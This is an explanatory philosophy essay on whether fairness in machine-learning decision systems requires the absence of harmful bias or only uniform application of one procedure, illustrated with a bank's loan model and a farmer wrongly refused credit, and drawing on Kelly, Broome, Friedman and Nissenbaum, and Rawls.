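# Does fairness in machine learning require the absence of harmful bias?

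## What do "harmful bias", "fairness" and "necessary condition" mean here?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that make or guide decisions about people do so fairly. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use them to decide on loans, and officials in many US states consult them on bail, sentencing and parole. The field grew quickly after 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported that one court tool treated Black defendants unfairly. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers now study it.

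Many people hold that a system cannot be fair if it has harmful bias. Others hold that a system is fair if it applies the same procedure to everyone, whatever the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, scholars often talk past one another because they don't say what they think fairness requires. People also talk past one another about "bias", because the word has several technical meanings that have nothing to do with wrongdoing.

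### From past loans to a yes or no

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It starts with records of past borrowers, called the training data. Each record pairs features, such as the borrower's income and history of paying debts on time, with a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that connects features to labels, and the rule it ends up with is called the model.

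Ideally, the rule would be a very large lookup table with a score for each combination of features. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the best possible score for an applicant with features x as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y is the label. This is the share of people with exactly those features who repay. If 80 out of 100 such people repay, the next applicant like them scores 0.8. But twenty yes-or-no features already allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, so the table soon has more cells than the bank has customers, and most of them would be empty. Practical methods therefore fit a simpler formula. Least squares, one of the oldest, picks the formula that minimizes the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past borrowers, where yᵢ is borrower i's actual label. The bank can then score people whose combination of features it has never seen.

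To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold above which it lends and below which it refuses. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, includes an interactive simulation of this step in which a good loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. If the score is an accurate probability of repayment, p, the expected profit on a loan is 300p − 700(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.7. A bank that wants to maximize profit therefore sets its threshold at 0.7, while one that wants to be right as often as possible sets it at 0.5. The profit-seeking bank turns away applicants between these thresholds, even though they are more likely than not to repay. At p = 0.6, for example, it would lose $100 on the average loan.

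The training data don't determine which threshold is correct. Somebody has to decide how bad it is to refuse a person who would have repaid, compared with lending to one who defaults. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make the general point that when developers choose the measure of success a model is built to do well on, they choose which kinds of performance count. So even a rule that a computer found by itself depends on human judgments about what matters.

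### Four meanings of "bias"

People who work on a model like the bank's use "bias" in at least four senses, and they usually mean it as an accusation in only one of them.

In its most harmless sense, bias is a constant in a formula. If the bank computes a score as w₁ × income + w₂ × payment record + b, engineers call b the bias, or bias term. It shifts every applicant's score by the same amount. A neural network chains together many small formulas of roughly this kind, so it contains many such constants. In a glossary for developers, Google tells readers not to confuse this term with bias in the ethical sense.

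For statisticians, bias is error that leans in one direction. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with random error, which can distort a single result but evens out on average. The bank's scores are biased in this sense if they are regularly too low for the self-employed, but not if they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low in no pattern. Removing this kind of bias is not always worthwhile. A rigid model may be consistently off by a little, while a flexible one fits the quirks of a small sample and makes large errors on new applicants. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, review cases where accepting some extra bias makes a model more accurate overall, though they add that the wrong choice of bias makes things worse.

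A model cannot learn without inductive bias, because the lookup table has empty cells. For any set of past borrowers, countless rules agree about everyone on file but disagree about the next applicant. To choose among them, the learner needs some assumption that the records do not supply, such as that simpler rules are better. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without such assumptions could not predict anything beyond its training cases. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares them with an assumption in human vision. Our visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is usually true, and so we see flat shaded circles as bumps and hollows.

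In the remaining sense, calling something biased is a moral complaint. Johnson imagines a woman, Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary "just seems" less suitable, for reasons the evaluator could not defend if questioned. The third is a computer program that learned from the records of successful past students, who were disproportionately men. All three reject her. The program has no opinion about women, but it makes the same inference from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable".

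A model can have one of these biases without the others. If a bank's scores match past repayment perfectly, they have no statistical bias relative to those records, but they may still be morally biased. Fazelpour and Danks argue that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because bias depends on where people use a model and for what purpose.

### Bias as departure from a norm

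In a 2022 book, the philosopher Thomas Kelly proposed that bias is a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A referee who consistently favours the home team departs from the norm of impartiality. A biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but its bias is not objectionable. For a bias to be objectionable, Kelly requires that the norm be genuine, meaning that it actually binds the person or institution in question.

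The account explains why people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about bias. Suppose the bank turns down most applicants from one poor district, where people do default more often. The bank has followed the norm for lenders if that norm is to score each applicant by the likelihood of repayment, but not if lenders also have a duty to avoid adding to disadvantages people never chose. The disagreement is then about which norms bind a lender, and testing the model can't settle that.

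Critics have found departures that do not look like bias. Johnson mentions a person who always mispronounces "Gödel". *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a harder case, a basketball referee who misapplies a rule and so makes the same wrong call every time, equally often against both teams. He is incompetent, but it seems odd to call him biased. Kelly defends his account against such examples by saying that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use and may depart from ordinary speech in borderline cases. He also observes that typical biases involve treating like cases differently. This observation helps more, since the referee treats the two teams alike. A bank whose model misjudges everybody to the same degree is in the referee's position. Its customers have a grievance, but it is not that the model puts some of them at a disadvantage.

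Philosophers still disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Johnson prefers a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever leads a thinker or machine from inadequate evidence to a definite conclusion, for good or ill. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of the word. Kelly's reply to both, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), argues that many standard examples of bias are not best understood as cases of inadequate evidence, and disputes Berker's suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. The answer seems to matter little for fairness, because Johnson accepts that a neutral account needs a further theory to tell bad biases from good ones, and any such theory will have to appeal to norms of some kind.

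*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance for industry, lists "fair with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST sorts the biases of AI systems into three categories and says each can occur without prejudice, partiality or discriminatory intent.

- **Systemic bias** lies in the normal practices of institutions and of society. Schwartz and colleagues note that it can come about simply because most people follow the existing rules. A bank that has always required ten years of domestic credit history shuts out recent immigrants, even if everyone who works there wishes them well.
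- **Computational and statistical bias** is systematic error in the data or the processing, often because the sample does not represent the population. A model that learned from salaried city customers may misjudge farmers whose income arrives once a year.
- **Human-cognitive bias** concerns how people take in what a system tells them and fill in what is missing. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.4 first may read the rest of the file in its light.

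Harmful bias, in the sense at issue between the two views, is a systematic tendency of a system to disadvantage some people in a way that harms them. Because this depends on what the system tends to do, a bank cannot rule out harmful bias in its model by showing that nobody meant any harm.

That definition leaves open whether to add the words "without justification". Waters and Honenberger point out that a hospital treats people unequally when it gives more care to patients at higher risk, and that we want it to do this. A bank that refuses people who are unlikely to repay also puts poorer applicants at a systematic disadvantage, and refusal can harm them. If harmful bias includes every such case, almost any system that selects people has it, and it is hard to believe that fairness requires its absence. If harmful bias includes only unjustified disadvantage, the claim that fair systems have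 none is close to true by definition. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of bias in computer systems is of this second kind, since it includes unfairness.

### What a person can complain about

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that fairness in machine learning has no agreed definition either. Two distinctions remove much of the confusion.

One distinction is whether what a person is due depends on how others fare. The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed in 1974 that sometimes it does and sometimes it does not. Comparative fairness means treating like cases alike. If two applicants are the same in every respect that matters and only one gets a loan, the other has been wronged. But applying this principle requires deciding which respects matter. One lender might say that applicants who are equally likely to repay should receive the same score, while another might say that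 applicants with the same score should turn out equally likely to repay. Both are ways of treating like cases alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for courtroom risk scores, and a model can satisfy one while violating the other.

Non-comparative fairness means treating a person as well as they ought to be treated, regardless of how others are treated. In an example Feinberg borrowed from American football, a Green Bay Packers player said that the coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, like dogs. Every player could complain of being treated worse than he ought to be, even though none could complain of favouritism.

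The encyclopedia's entry gives a machine learning version, in which several borrowers named Jamila happen to have defaulted in the training data, so the model gives lower scores to people with that name. A new applicant called Jamila, who would have repaid, loses points for something that has no bearing on her finances. She can object to this without comparing herself with an equally safe applicant called Anna. It is less clear how serious the wrong is. Creel and Hellman, whose work the entry discusses, think an arbitrary mistake of this kind becomes a moral concern only when every lender's model has the same quirk and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere.

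Some scholars use "fairness" only for the comparative kind and call the rest "justice". US constitutional law similarly distinguishes equal protection from due process. This choice of words is harmless, but anyone who defends a system as fair because it treats everyone equally badly should still answer the complaint that it treats them badly, even if that complaint is classed as one of "justice".

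The other distinction separates procedural fairness, the fairness of the way the bank reaches a decision, from outcome fairness, the fairness of the results its decisions produce. It cuts across the first, so a disappointed applicant might say any of four things:

| | About the procedure | About the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparative** | "The bank judged me by one rule and my neighbour by another." | "People from my district who would repay get loans less often than people from yours who would repay." |
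| **Non-comparative** | "The bank would not tell me why it refused me, so I could not correct the error in my file." | "I would have repaid, and the bank turned me down." |

Uniform application, or applying the same rule in the same way to every person, resolves the complaint in the top left. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it also resolves the others.

### The two claims

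A necessary condition for something is one that must be met for it to hold. Applying is necessary for getting a loan, because the bank lends only to people who have applied. It is not sufficient, because the bank turns many applicants down. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. If the bank lends to every applicant who scores above 0.7, then a score of 0.8 is sufficient for an applicant to get a loan. That score may not be necessary, because the bank might also lend to some people with lower scores who can offer a guarantor. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is necessary or that it is sufficient.

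The two views can now be stated precisely:

- **(N)** A system is fair *only if* it is free of harmful bias.
- **(P)** A system is fair *if* it applies the same procedure to everyone.

According to N, the absence of harmful bias is necessary for fairness. This doesn't imply that it is sufficient, so a supporter of N can agree that an unbiased system might be unfair for some other reason. To refute N, a critic needs an example of a fair system that has harmful bias. According to P, applying one procedure to everyone is sufficient for fairness. Because P doesn't make this necessary, its supporters can still think it fair for a bank to change its procedure for a blind applicant. A critic of P needs an example of a system that applies one procedure to everyone and is unfair.

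N and P do not contradict each other by themselves. Suppose the bank's model applies one rule to every applicant. The model is then fair by P, and anything fair is free of harmful bias by N, so the model is free of harmful bias. Anyone who accepts both claims must therefore accept a third, that applying the same rule to everyone guarantees the absence of harmful bias. N and P can both be true if this third claim is true, but if even one system could apply the same rule to everyone and still have harmful bias, at least one of them is false.

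All of this assumes that "fair" means the same thing in both claims. If N were only about outcomes and P only about procedures, both could be true of a single biased model with a fair procedure and unfair results. Some real arguments are probably of this kind, and end once people notice that they are using "fair" differently. Often, though, people want to decide whether the bank may keep using its model, and then they need to know which sort of fairness takes priority.

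Public Discourse (2023), reviewing Kelly's book, suggests that an unbiased process can have a biased outcome. Its example is asking ChatGPT for a random description of a philosopher's work and getting one that flatters the philosopher. This example does not show that uniform application and harmful bias can exist together, because a single flattering description is not a systematic tendency and so would not count as harmful bias.

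Wattenberg and colleagues' loan simulation is a better candidate. Its two groups, blue and orange, are equally likely to repay, but their scores are distributed slightly differently. When the bank chooses the most profitable single threshold for everybody, the orange group receives fewer loans, and orange applicants who would have repaid are less likely to get a loan than blue applicants who would have repaid. The pattern is systematic, and it deprives people of loans they could have used. Because the data are synthetic, the simulation doesn't show how often this happens to real borrowers, but one possible exception is enough to refute a claim about every uniformly applied system.

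A supporter of P can reply in two ways. They can add "without justification" to the definition of harmful bias and argue that the bank is justified, perhaps because it has no better score to use. That would preserve the third claim in this case, but they would have to defend the justification in each new case. Or they can accept that the model has harmful bias but say it is still fair, which means rejecting N. A supporter of N will conclude that the bank is unfair even though it holds everyone to one standard, which means rejecting P. The example doesn't show which claim is true, and it is consistent with both being false.

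## Why think that a fair system must be free of harmful bias?

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early and influential account of why bias is a defect in computer systems. In 1996, after examining systems then in use, they proposed calling a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They count discrimination as unfair if the system denies people a good or an opportunity, or assigns them something undesirable, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. For example, an automated credit adviser is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on creditworthiness. Rejecting people who have consistently failed to pay their bills would not make it biased, since a lender can reasonably want to avoid such customers.

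A one-off glitch that stops somebody getting a loan is not bias on this definition, because it isn't systematic. A systematic error isn't always bias either. During the 1991 Gulf War, a clock fault made American Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, and 28 Americans died when an Iraqi missile got through at Dhahran. Friedman and Nissenbaum don't count this fault as bias, because it did not discriminate unfairly between people.

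They also sorted biases by source. Pre-existing bias exists before the system does, for example when a bank's staff distrust one district and write that distrust into the lending rules. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. If the bank's software lists applications alphabetically and the month's money tends to run out before the letter W, Ms Williams is at a disadvantage nobody intended. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because circumstances have changed. A model that suited a town of factory workers may serve it badly after the factory closes and people turn to freelance work.

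Friedman and Nissenbaum concluded that freedom from bias should be one of the criteria by which people judge the quality of a system, alongside reliability, accuracy and efficiency. This is weaker than N. Engineers don't refuse to call a program reliable because it crashed once, and a system could likewise be better or worse with respect to bias without there being a point at which it stops being fair. N needs an argument of its own, and the most natural one is short:

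1. A fair system does not systematically disadvantage people without a reason that justifies doing so.
2. A system with harmful bias systematically disadvantages people without such a reason.
3. Therefore, a system with harmful bias is not fair.

The conclusion follows from the premises and is equivalent to N, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. Premise 1 is a moral claim, and philosophers have offered several quite different theories of fairness that might support it. An example makes these theories easier to compare.

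Suppose a farmer, Ines, asks the bank for a loan to buy seed. She sells her harvest once a year, so her account shows one large deposit followed by eleven months of withdrawals. The bank's model learned mostly from people with monthly salaries, for whom a long gap between deposits usually means financial trouble, and it gives her a score of 0.6. Farmers with accounts like hers actually repay nine times out of ten. The bank lends only above 0.7, so it turns her down, as it does most farmers. Nobody at the bank knows about the error. It also costs the bank money, because if a good loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, as in the earlier simulation, a loan to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying earns $200 on average.

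### Equal claims

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, summarize the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness as the requirement to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good when the reason they should receive it is a duty owed to them. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He promised to repay both men, so their claims are equally strong, and each should get the same fraction of what he is owed, which is 10 for Abram and 30 for Benvolio. Claims can also differ in strength. If Anna worked one day a week on a joint project, Beta worked three, and the result is worth 20, then Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

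Ines may not have a claim on the bank, because a need does not create a claim against everybody who could meet it. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped in the past, but on very few other people. But Broome leaves open what creates claims, and a plausible source here is the bank's offer to lend to people who are likely to repay. If that offer creates claims, and a claim is stronger the more likely the applicant is to repay, then Ines has as strong a claim as a salaried applicant with the same 0.9 chance of repaying. The bank lends to the salaried applicant and not to her, so it treats equal claims unequally.

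Broome's theory also helps to explain why premise 1 is about *systematic* disadvantage. Suppose two applicants have equal claims to a loan, but the bank can afford to make only one. As Piller explains, Broome thinks a lottery is then fairer than simply picking someone, though still not perfectly fair. One applicant goes without, but both had the same chance. A model that makes random mistakes resembles a lottery in that equally reliable applicants run the same risk of a wrongful refusal. Under the bank's model, Ines runs a higher risk than some equally reliable applicants.

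For Broome, fairness is purely comparative, so the bank could also be perfectly fair to its applicants by refusing them all. He doesn't recommend this, because he thinks that morality in general, though not fairness, requires satisfying people's claims, and that other considerations can outweigh fairness. If a doctor can save either one patient or two others, and all three have equal claims, only saving nobody would be perfectly fair, but the doctor should obviously save somebody. So a defender of N who relies on Broome can admit that a bank should sometimes keep using an unfair model, since N is only a claim about when a system is fair.

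Wintein and Heilmann think fairness also has an absolute side. If Romeo paid his creditors 5 and 15 and kept the other 20, they could complain of unfairness on Wintein and Heilmann's theory but not on Broome's. This matters less for Ines. She could complain of absolute unfairness only if the bank owed her a loan regardless of what it owed other people. It is much easier to believe that the bank owes her the same treatment as equally reliable applicants.

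### Equal concern

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much the decision-maker cares about the plight of people from one group relative to those from another, and not on the outcomes for the groups. They draw on P. F. Strawson, who understood resentment as a response to people who fail to show us the goodwill we demand of them, and on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the labour market. In their view, one can see unequal concern in the thresholds that a decision-maker applies to different groups.

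The bank's threshold of 0.7 reflects how it weighs its two kinds of mistake. If it gives weight *a* to refusing somebody who would have repaid and weight *b* to lending to somebody who defaults, the threshold is b/(a + b). Here a = 300 and b = 700. Suppose the bank gives only half as much weight to wrongly refusing a farmer, so that a = 150. The threshold for farmers rises to 700/850, or about 0.82. The bank would then refuse a farmer who scored 0.75 but lend to anybody else with the same score, and the farmer could reasonably resent that.

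Equal concern can lead to unequal thresholds. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that a uniform threshold is appropriate when mistakes are equally bad for everyone, but that a different threshold for one group can be justified, and even required, when mistakes are worse for its members. For example, a refusal just before sowing might cost a farmer a year's income, while a salaried applicant could try again next month. If the bank therefore set *a* at 700 for farmers, their threshold would fall to 0.5 and Ines would get her loan despite the faulty score.

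In the case as described, however, the bank applies 0.7 to everybody and doesn't know about its model's error on farmers. Her refusal shows no lack of concern, so on this view the bank has apparently not been unfair to her, which is awkward for a defender of N. On the equal-concern view, the bank is unfair only if its ignorance is a sign of indifference, say because it checked the model on salaried customers and never thought to check it on farmers, or if it finds the error and doesn't fix it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat it as *prima facie* evidence of unfairness when the ratio of the two kinds of mistake differs between groups. A bank that had looked carefully and missed the problem could presumably rebut that evidence.

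### Relevant reasons

Ines might not care much about either theory, and might simply say that the bank had no good reason to turn her down. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on fairness, justice and equality, discusses the common idea that a fair procedure isn't arbitrary. Following Creel and Hellman, it considers three meanings of "arbitrary": that nobody could have predicted the decision, that no rule fixed in advance constrained it, or that no rational justification supports it. The refusal wasn't arbitrary in the first two senses, since the bank had a fixed rule and anybody who knew it could have worked out her score. But it lacked a rational justification, because a long gap between deposits is a reason to worry about somebody who is normally paid every month but not about a farmer.

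The bank could answer that the model did find a correlation between gaps and defaults. But it could defend almost any feature the model uses this way, because learning algorithms pick features for their correlation with the label. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that data science can "seemingly make any data point or attribute appear relevant". If every correlation counts as a relevant reason, requiring relevant reasons rules out almost nothing.

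The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested a way to be more demanding. He thought the precept "treat like cases alike" stays constant, while the test of which cases are alike varies with the purpose. The bank's purpose is to find people who will repay, and by that test Ines is like the salaried applicants who repay nine times out of ten, and unlike those whose wages have stopped. The correlation holds across the bank's customers as a whole but not among farmers such as Ines.

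This is probably the best support for premise 1, because it doesn't assume that anyone has a claim to a loan or that the bank's managers have any particular feelings. It also supports a stronger claim than the premise needs, since a reason can be bad even if it affects only one person once. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, helps explain why a pattern makes things worse. It argues that race and gender deserve special concern because they have been the basis of systematic disadvantage in many areas of life at once, and that left-handedness would deserve it too if it largely determined people's position in society. One lender's mistake about farmers falls far short of such systematic disadvantage, but it would be more serious if farmers met the same mistake at every bank and when they tried to rent a house.

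### Is N true by definition?

Premise 2 depends on what "harmful bias" means. If unfairness is part of the definition, as it is for Friedman and Nissenbaum, N is true but doesn't settle which systems are fair. People who think that a uniformly applied rule is always fair can accept N. They will say that the bank judged Ines by the same rule as everybody else, so it did not discriminate unfairly, and its model therefore isn't biased. Their opponents also accept N but still disagree with them about whether the bank treated Ines fairly.

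If harmful bias is instead any systematic disadvantage that harms people, N is a substantial claim, but it is false. The credit adviser that turns away people who never pay their bills systematically disadvantages them and harms some of them, yet the refusals are fair.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* examines a similar choice. On a descriptive definition, an algorithm is biased if its predictions are more accurate for some classes of people than for others. This kind of bias doesn't imply that anyone should fix the algorithm, unless we also assume that every such difference is objectionable. An imagined program that screens for diabetic eye disease shows why that assumption is doubtful. Trained graders detect 90% of the patients who need to see a specialist. The program detects 97% of those in one ethnic group, M, and 100% of those in other groups. It is biased in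 the descriptive sense, but it improves detection for every group. Some egalitarians will still object to the new gap between groups, while people who think justice requires only a decent minimum probably won't.

The paper favors a moral definition, partly because people normally hear "biased" as an accusation, even when the speaker means only to describe something. Edenberg and Wood (2023) argue in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* that sorting out the neutral senses of the word can weaken public calls for justice and help the companies that build and deploy these systems avoid accountability. Both points are good reasons to be careful with the word in public. But they do not make N any less trivial, because a company that asks what it did wrong deserves a better answer than that its model is biased and that biased models are wrong by definition.

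The paper itself proposes calling an algorithm biased only if its use would wrongfully create or deepen unjust inequalities and critics can justify this charge to the public. A charge can be justified to the public if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, and a disagreement is reasonable if it would survive flawless reasoning by well-motivated people with equally good evidence. The screening program would not count as biased if it detected 97% of the patients in M. If it detected only 89%, it would fall below the standard that human graders already meet. The paper argues that even libertarians could then object, because a physician who used the program would be deceiving patients who rightly expect that standard.

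The aim is to stop activists and regulators from imposing one contested theory of justice on everyone else. But the definition still contains "wrongfully" and "unjust", so N remains close to a tautology. The requirement that nobody could reasonably disagree also seems to concern when it is acceptable to press an accusation, not whether the accusation is true.

### A middle definition

A better definition would exclude the credit adviser's justified refusals without relying on the idea of fairness to do so. One way is to replace "without justification" with a condition that people can investigate:

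> A system has harmful bias if it systematically disadvantages some people in a way that harms them, and its legitimate purpose does not require that disadvantage.

A purpose requires a disadvantage when no available alternative would serve the purpose about as well with less disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view about accuracy from Lazar and Stone, who hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others.

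On the middle definition, the adviser that rejects people who never pay has no harmful bias, because a lender can't stay in business without some such rule. The model that rejected Ines does, because the bank could count deposits over a year instead of a month and make more money. N now implies that the bank's model is not fair, a claim that someone can deny without misusing words. The manager might grant that the model shuts out farmers for no purpose, yet insist that it is fair because the bank applied one rule to everybody in good faith.

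Premise 2 is now true by definition, so the argument depends on premise 1, which now means that a fair system does not systematically harm people unless its legitimate purpose requires it. The demand for relevant reasons directly supports this premise, since the bank's purpose gives no reason to refuse Ines. Broome's theory also supports it if applicants who serve the purpose equally well have equal claims.

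The definition needs the word "legitimate" because a landlord who wants to keep an ethnic group out of a building does need a rule that excludes them. But that word brings back some moral judgement, so a defender of N needs an independent view of which purposes people may pursue. This isn't circular, since people can agree that a bank may lend for profit before they have decided whether its model is fair. The definition still doesn't settle how much profit a bank must give up to remove a bias. If fixing the model cost $1 per loan, the old version would hardly serve the bank's purpose better, but at $100 per loan it is much less clear whether the bank must fix it.

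The definition also makes bias depend on what alternatives are available. If nobody knows how to detect more than 97% of cases in group M, the screening program has no harmful bias. If a retrained version would reach 99% with little effort or expense, a clinic that keeps the old version is using a harmfully biased system, even though the system itself has not changed. A missed diagnosis is just as bad for patients in M either way, but in the first case their complaint is about the limits of medicine, not about bias.

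Defenders must also decide which harms count. Kong (2025) criticizes research on fair machine learning for focusing only on whether models distribute benefits equally. Kate Crawford, whose work Edenberg and Wood discuss, similarly distinguishes harms of allocation from harms of representation. A wife suffers a harm of allocation if she gets a lower credit limit than a husband with the same finances. Harms of representation occur when a system reinforces a group's subordinate standing, for instance through stereotypes. If only harms of allocation count, a system could systematically demean people and still satisfy N.

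The case is harder when the purpose does require the disadvantage, but only because of past injustice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank that lends less often to an ethnic minority whose members are in fact less likely to repay because of discrimination in schools, housing and jobs. Under the middle definition, taken at face value, the bank's model has no harmful bias, so anyone who thinks the model is unfair will need a further argument.

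Finally, because the definition does not depend on what anyone knew or intended, the model that rejected Ines was harmfully biased from the first day. N therefore conflicts with the view that fairness is only a matter of concern. It also gives the bank a reason to test its model on farmers before one of them complains.

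## Is it enough to apply the same procedure to everyone?

The bank manager thinks the model was fair to Ines because the bank applied the same rule to everyone. This reasoning relies on claim P, that applying the same procedure to everyone is enough for fairness. People have better reasons to believe P than wanting to avoid blame.

### The case for one rule

Suppose that before the bank had a model, its loan officers interviewed applicants and followed their instincts. One officer favored people from his old school, another was stricter on Fridays, and a rejected applicant couldn't find out whether a different officer would have said yes. A fixed rule prevents this. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls the impartial and consistent administration of rules "formal justice", whatever the rules are. He thinks it excludes significant kinds of injustice, because officials who follow the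 rules can't let friendship or money decide particular cases.

Rawls adds that consistency is often worth having even when the laws are unjust, because people who know what the rules require can try to protect themselves. If Ines knew that the model counted months without a deposit, she could ask the grain merchant to pay her in instalments, or try another bank. She couldn't plan this way if the decision depended on an officer's mood. But consistency only helps in this way if people can find out what the rule is, and a learned formula with thousands of weights may be as hard to predict as the officer was. A defender of P who cares about predictability should therefore want the bank to use a model it can explain.

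Defenders of P can also appeal to responsibility. Suppose everyone takes the same driving test, and people from poor families fail more often because they could afford fewer lessons. The examiner didn't make anybody poor, and the gap in pass rates reflects a difference that existed before the test. Defenders can say the same about a bank that lends less in a district where more people default. The bank favours nobody, and it isn't responsible for the differences between applicants that cause any inequality in the results. If a lender is unfair only when it plays favourites or is responsible for the inequality, the bank is fair.

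Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, accepts part of this. Project teams must be able to certify that a rule used for one person will apply in the same way to any other, and that the same inputs will always reproduce the same output. This stops anyone from changing the rule to put a particular person at a disadvantage. But uniform application is only one item under the heading of "design fairness". Under three other headings, Leslie requires that the data be representative and accurate, that the results not have discriminatory or inequitable effects on people's lives, and that the staff who use the system be trained to do so without bias. Leslie treats all of this as a minimum. If the guide is right, uniform application is necessary for fairness but not sufficient, so P is false.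 But the guide is a practical handbook, and a defender of P can fairly ask for an argument that the other requirements are necessary.

The requirement about staff shows a gap in the manager's position. Leslie describes some users who defer to a system's output without thinking and others who distrust and ignore it. Suppose an officer accepts low scores for strangers but overrides them for acquaintances. The bank then treats applicants differently even though the software treats them alike. P is plausible only if "procedure" covers everything that happens between the application and the decision.

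### A rule against group B

Suppose another lender refuses everyone in group B, an ethnic minority, and lends to everyone else. It publishes this rule in advance, checks every applicant's group and never makes an exception. The lender meets P's condition but is plainly unfair, so P as stated is false.

Any rule that selects people treats some of them worse than others. The bank, for example, lends to people who score 0.8 and refuses people who score 0.6. So if the manager objects that this lender doesn't treat people the same because it treats members of B worse, the same objection applies to the bank. Uniform application requires only that a rule be applied the same way to every case it covers, whatever the rule contains.

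This is easy to see in mathematical terms. A lender applies one rule to everyone if each decision equals f(x), where x stands for the applicant's features and f is the same function for all. Now suppose it has one formula for group A and a harsher one for group B. It can combine them into a single function that takes the applicant's group as an input and uses the matching formula:

f(x, group) = f_A(x) if the group is A, and f_B(x) if the group is B.

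The lender could even write favouritism into the function, with a clause that approves the manager's cousins. A ban on changing the rule to target particular people wouldn't prevent this if the clause had been there from the start.

Rawls makes the same observation about whole societies. Officials could run a slave or caste society consistently, treating similar cases similarly according to that society's own view of which similarities matter. He also discusses the idea that grossly unjust institutions are rarely run this way, because people who hold the rights of others in contempt are unlikely to have scruples about the rule of law. He finds this plausible but doesn't examine it. If it is true, the consistency of officials is some evidence that their rules are just.

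Even so, the idea wouldn't apply to computers, because it relies on a connection in human character between being willing to follow rules and being willing to respect other people. A program applies a cruel rule as consistently as a decent one, without anyone having to exercise self-restraint. The consistency of the bank's software is therefore no evidence that its rule is good.

The usual fix is blindness, or fairness through unawareness, in which the lender leaves protected attributes such as race and sex out of the model. P then becomes the claim that a system is fair if it applies the same blind procedure to everyone. This excludes the rule against group B, and an inspector can check for blindness by reading the list of inputs. But a model can often reconstruct a missing attribute from correlated features, such as a postcode, so Leslie tells teams to search the trained model for hidden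 proxies.

Blindness to protected attributes would be too weak a requirement even if no other inputs acted as proxies for them. A lender that refuses everyone born on a Tuesday uses no protected attribute, but about a seventh of its applicants could reasonably object that the weekday of their birth is irrelevant to whether they will repay a loan. To exclude this rule, P must also require that the inputs be relevant to the purpose of the decision.

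The bank's model is a harder case than the Tuesday rule. Months without a deposit are associated with default across all the bank's customers, though not among farmers. If a feature only has to be relevant across all customers, the manager can still say that the model is fair. If it has to be relevant among people like the applicant, Ines's complaint succeeds. The argument from responsibility depends on the same choice. Ines was refused because her deposits follow a different pattern from a salaried applicant's, but the bank is responsible for treating that difference as a sign of risk.

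### Cakes, trials and bets

Rawls distinguishes three relationships between procedures and results. Only one of them supports the claim, which a defender of P might make, that whatever results a decent procedure produces are fair.

Rawls calls the first kind "perfect procedural justice." For example, several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If the person who cuts has to take the last piece, they will cut equal slices to get as much as possible. The standard for the right result doesn't depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to produce that result. Rawls thinks that when much is at stake, such cases are rare, if they exist at all.

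In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome, but no workable procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The court should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that it will.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If a group of people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. Rawls requires that each bet have an expected gain of zero, that everyone enter freely, and that nobody cheat. The betting must also actually take place, so a person can't justify taking your savings by saying that you might have lost them in a fair game.

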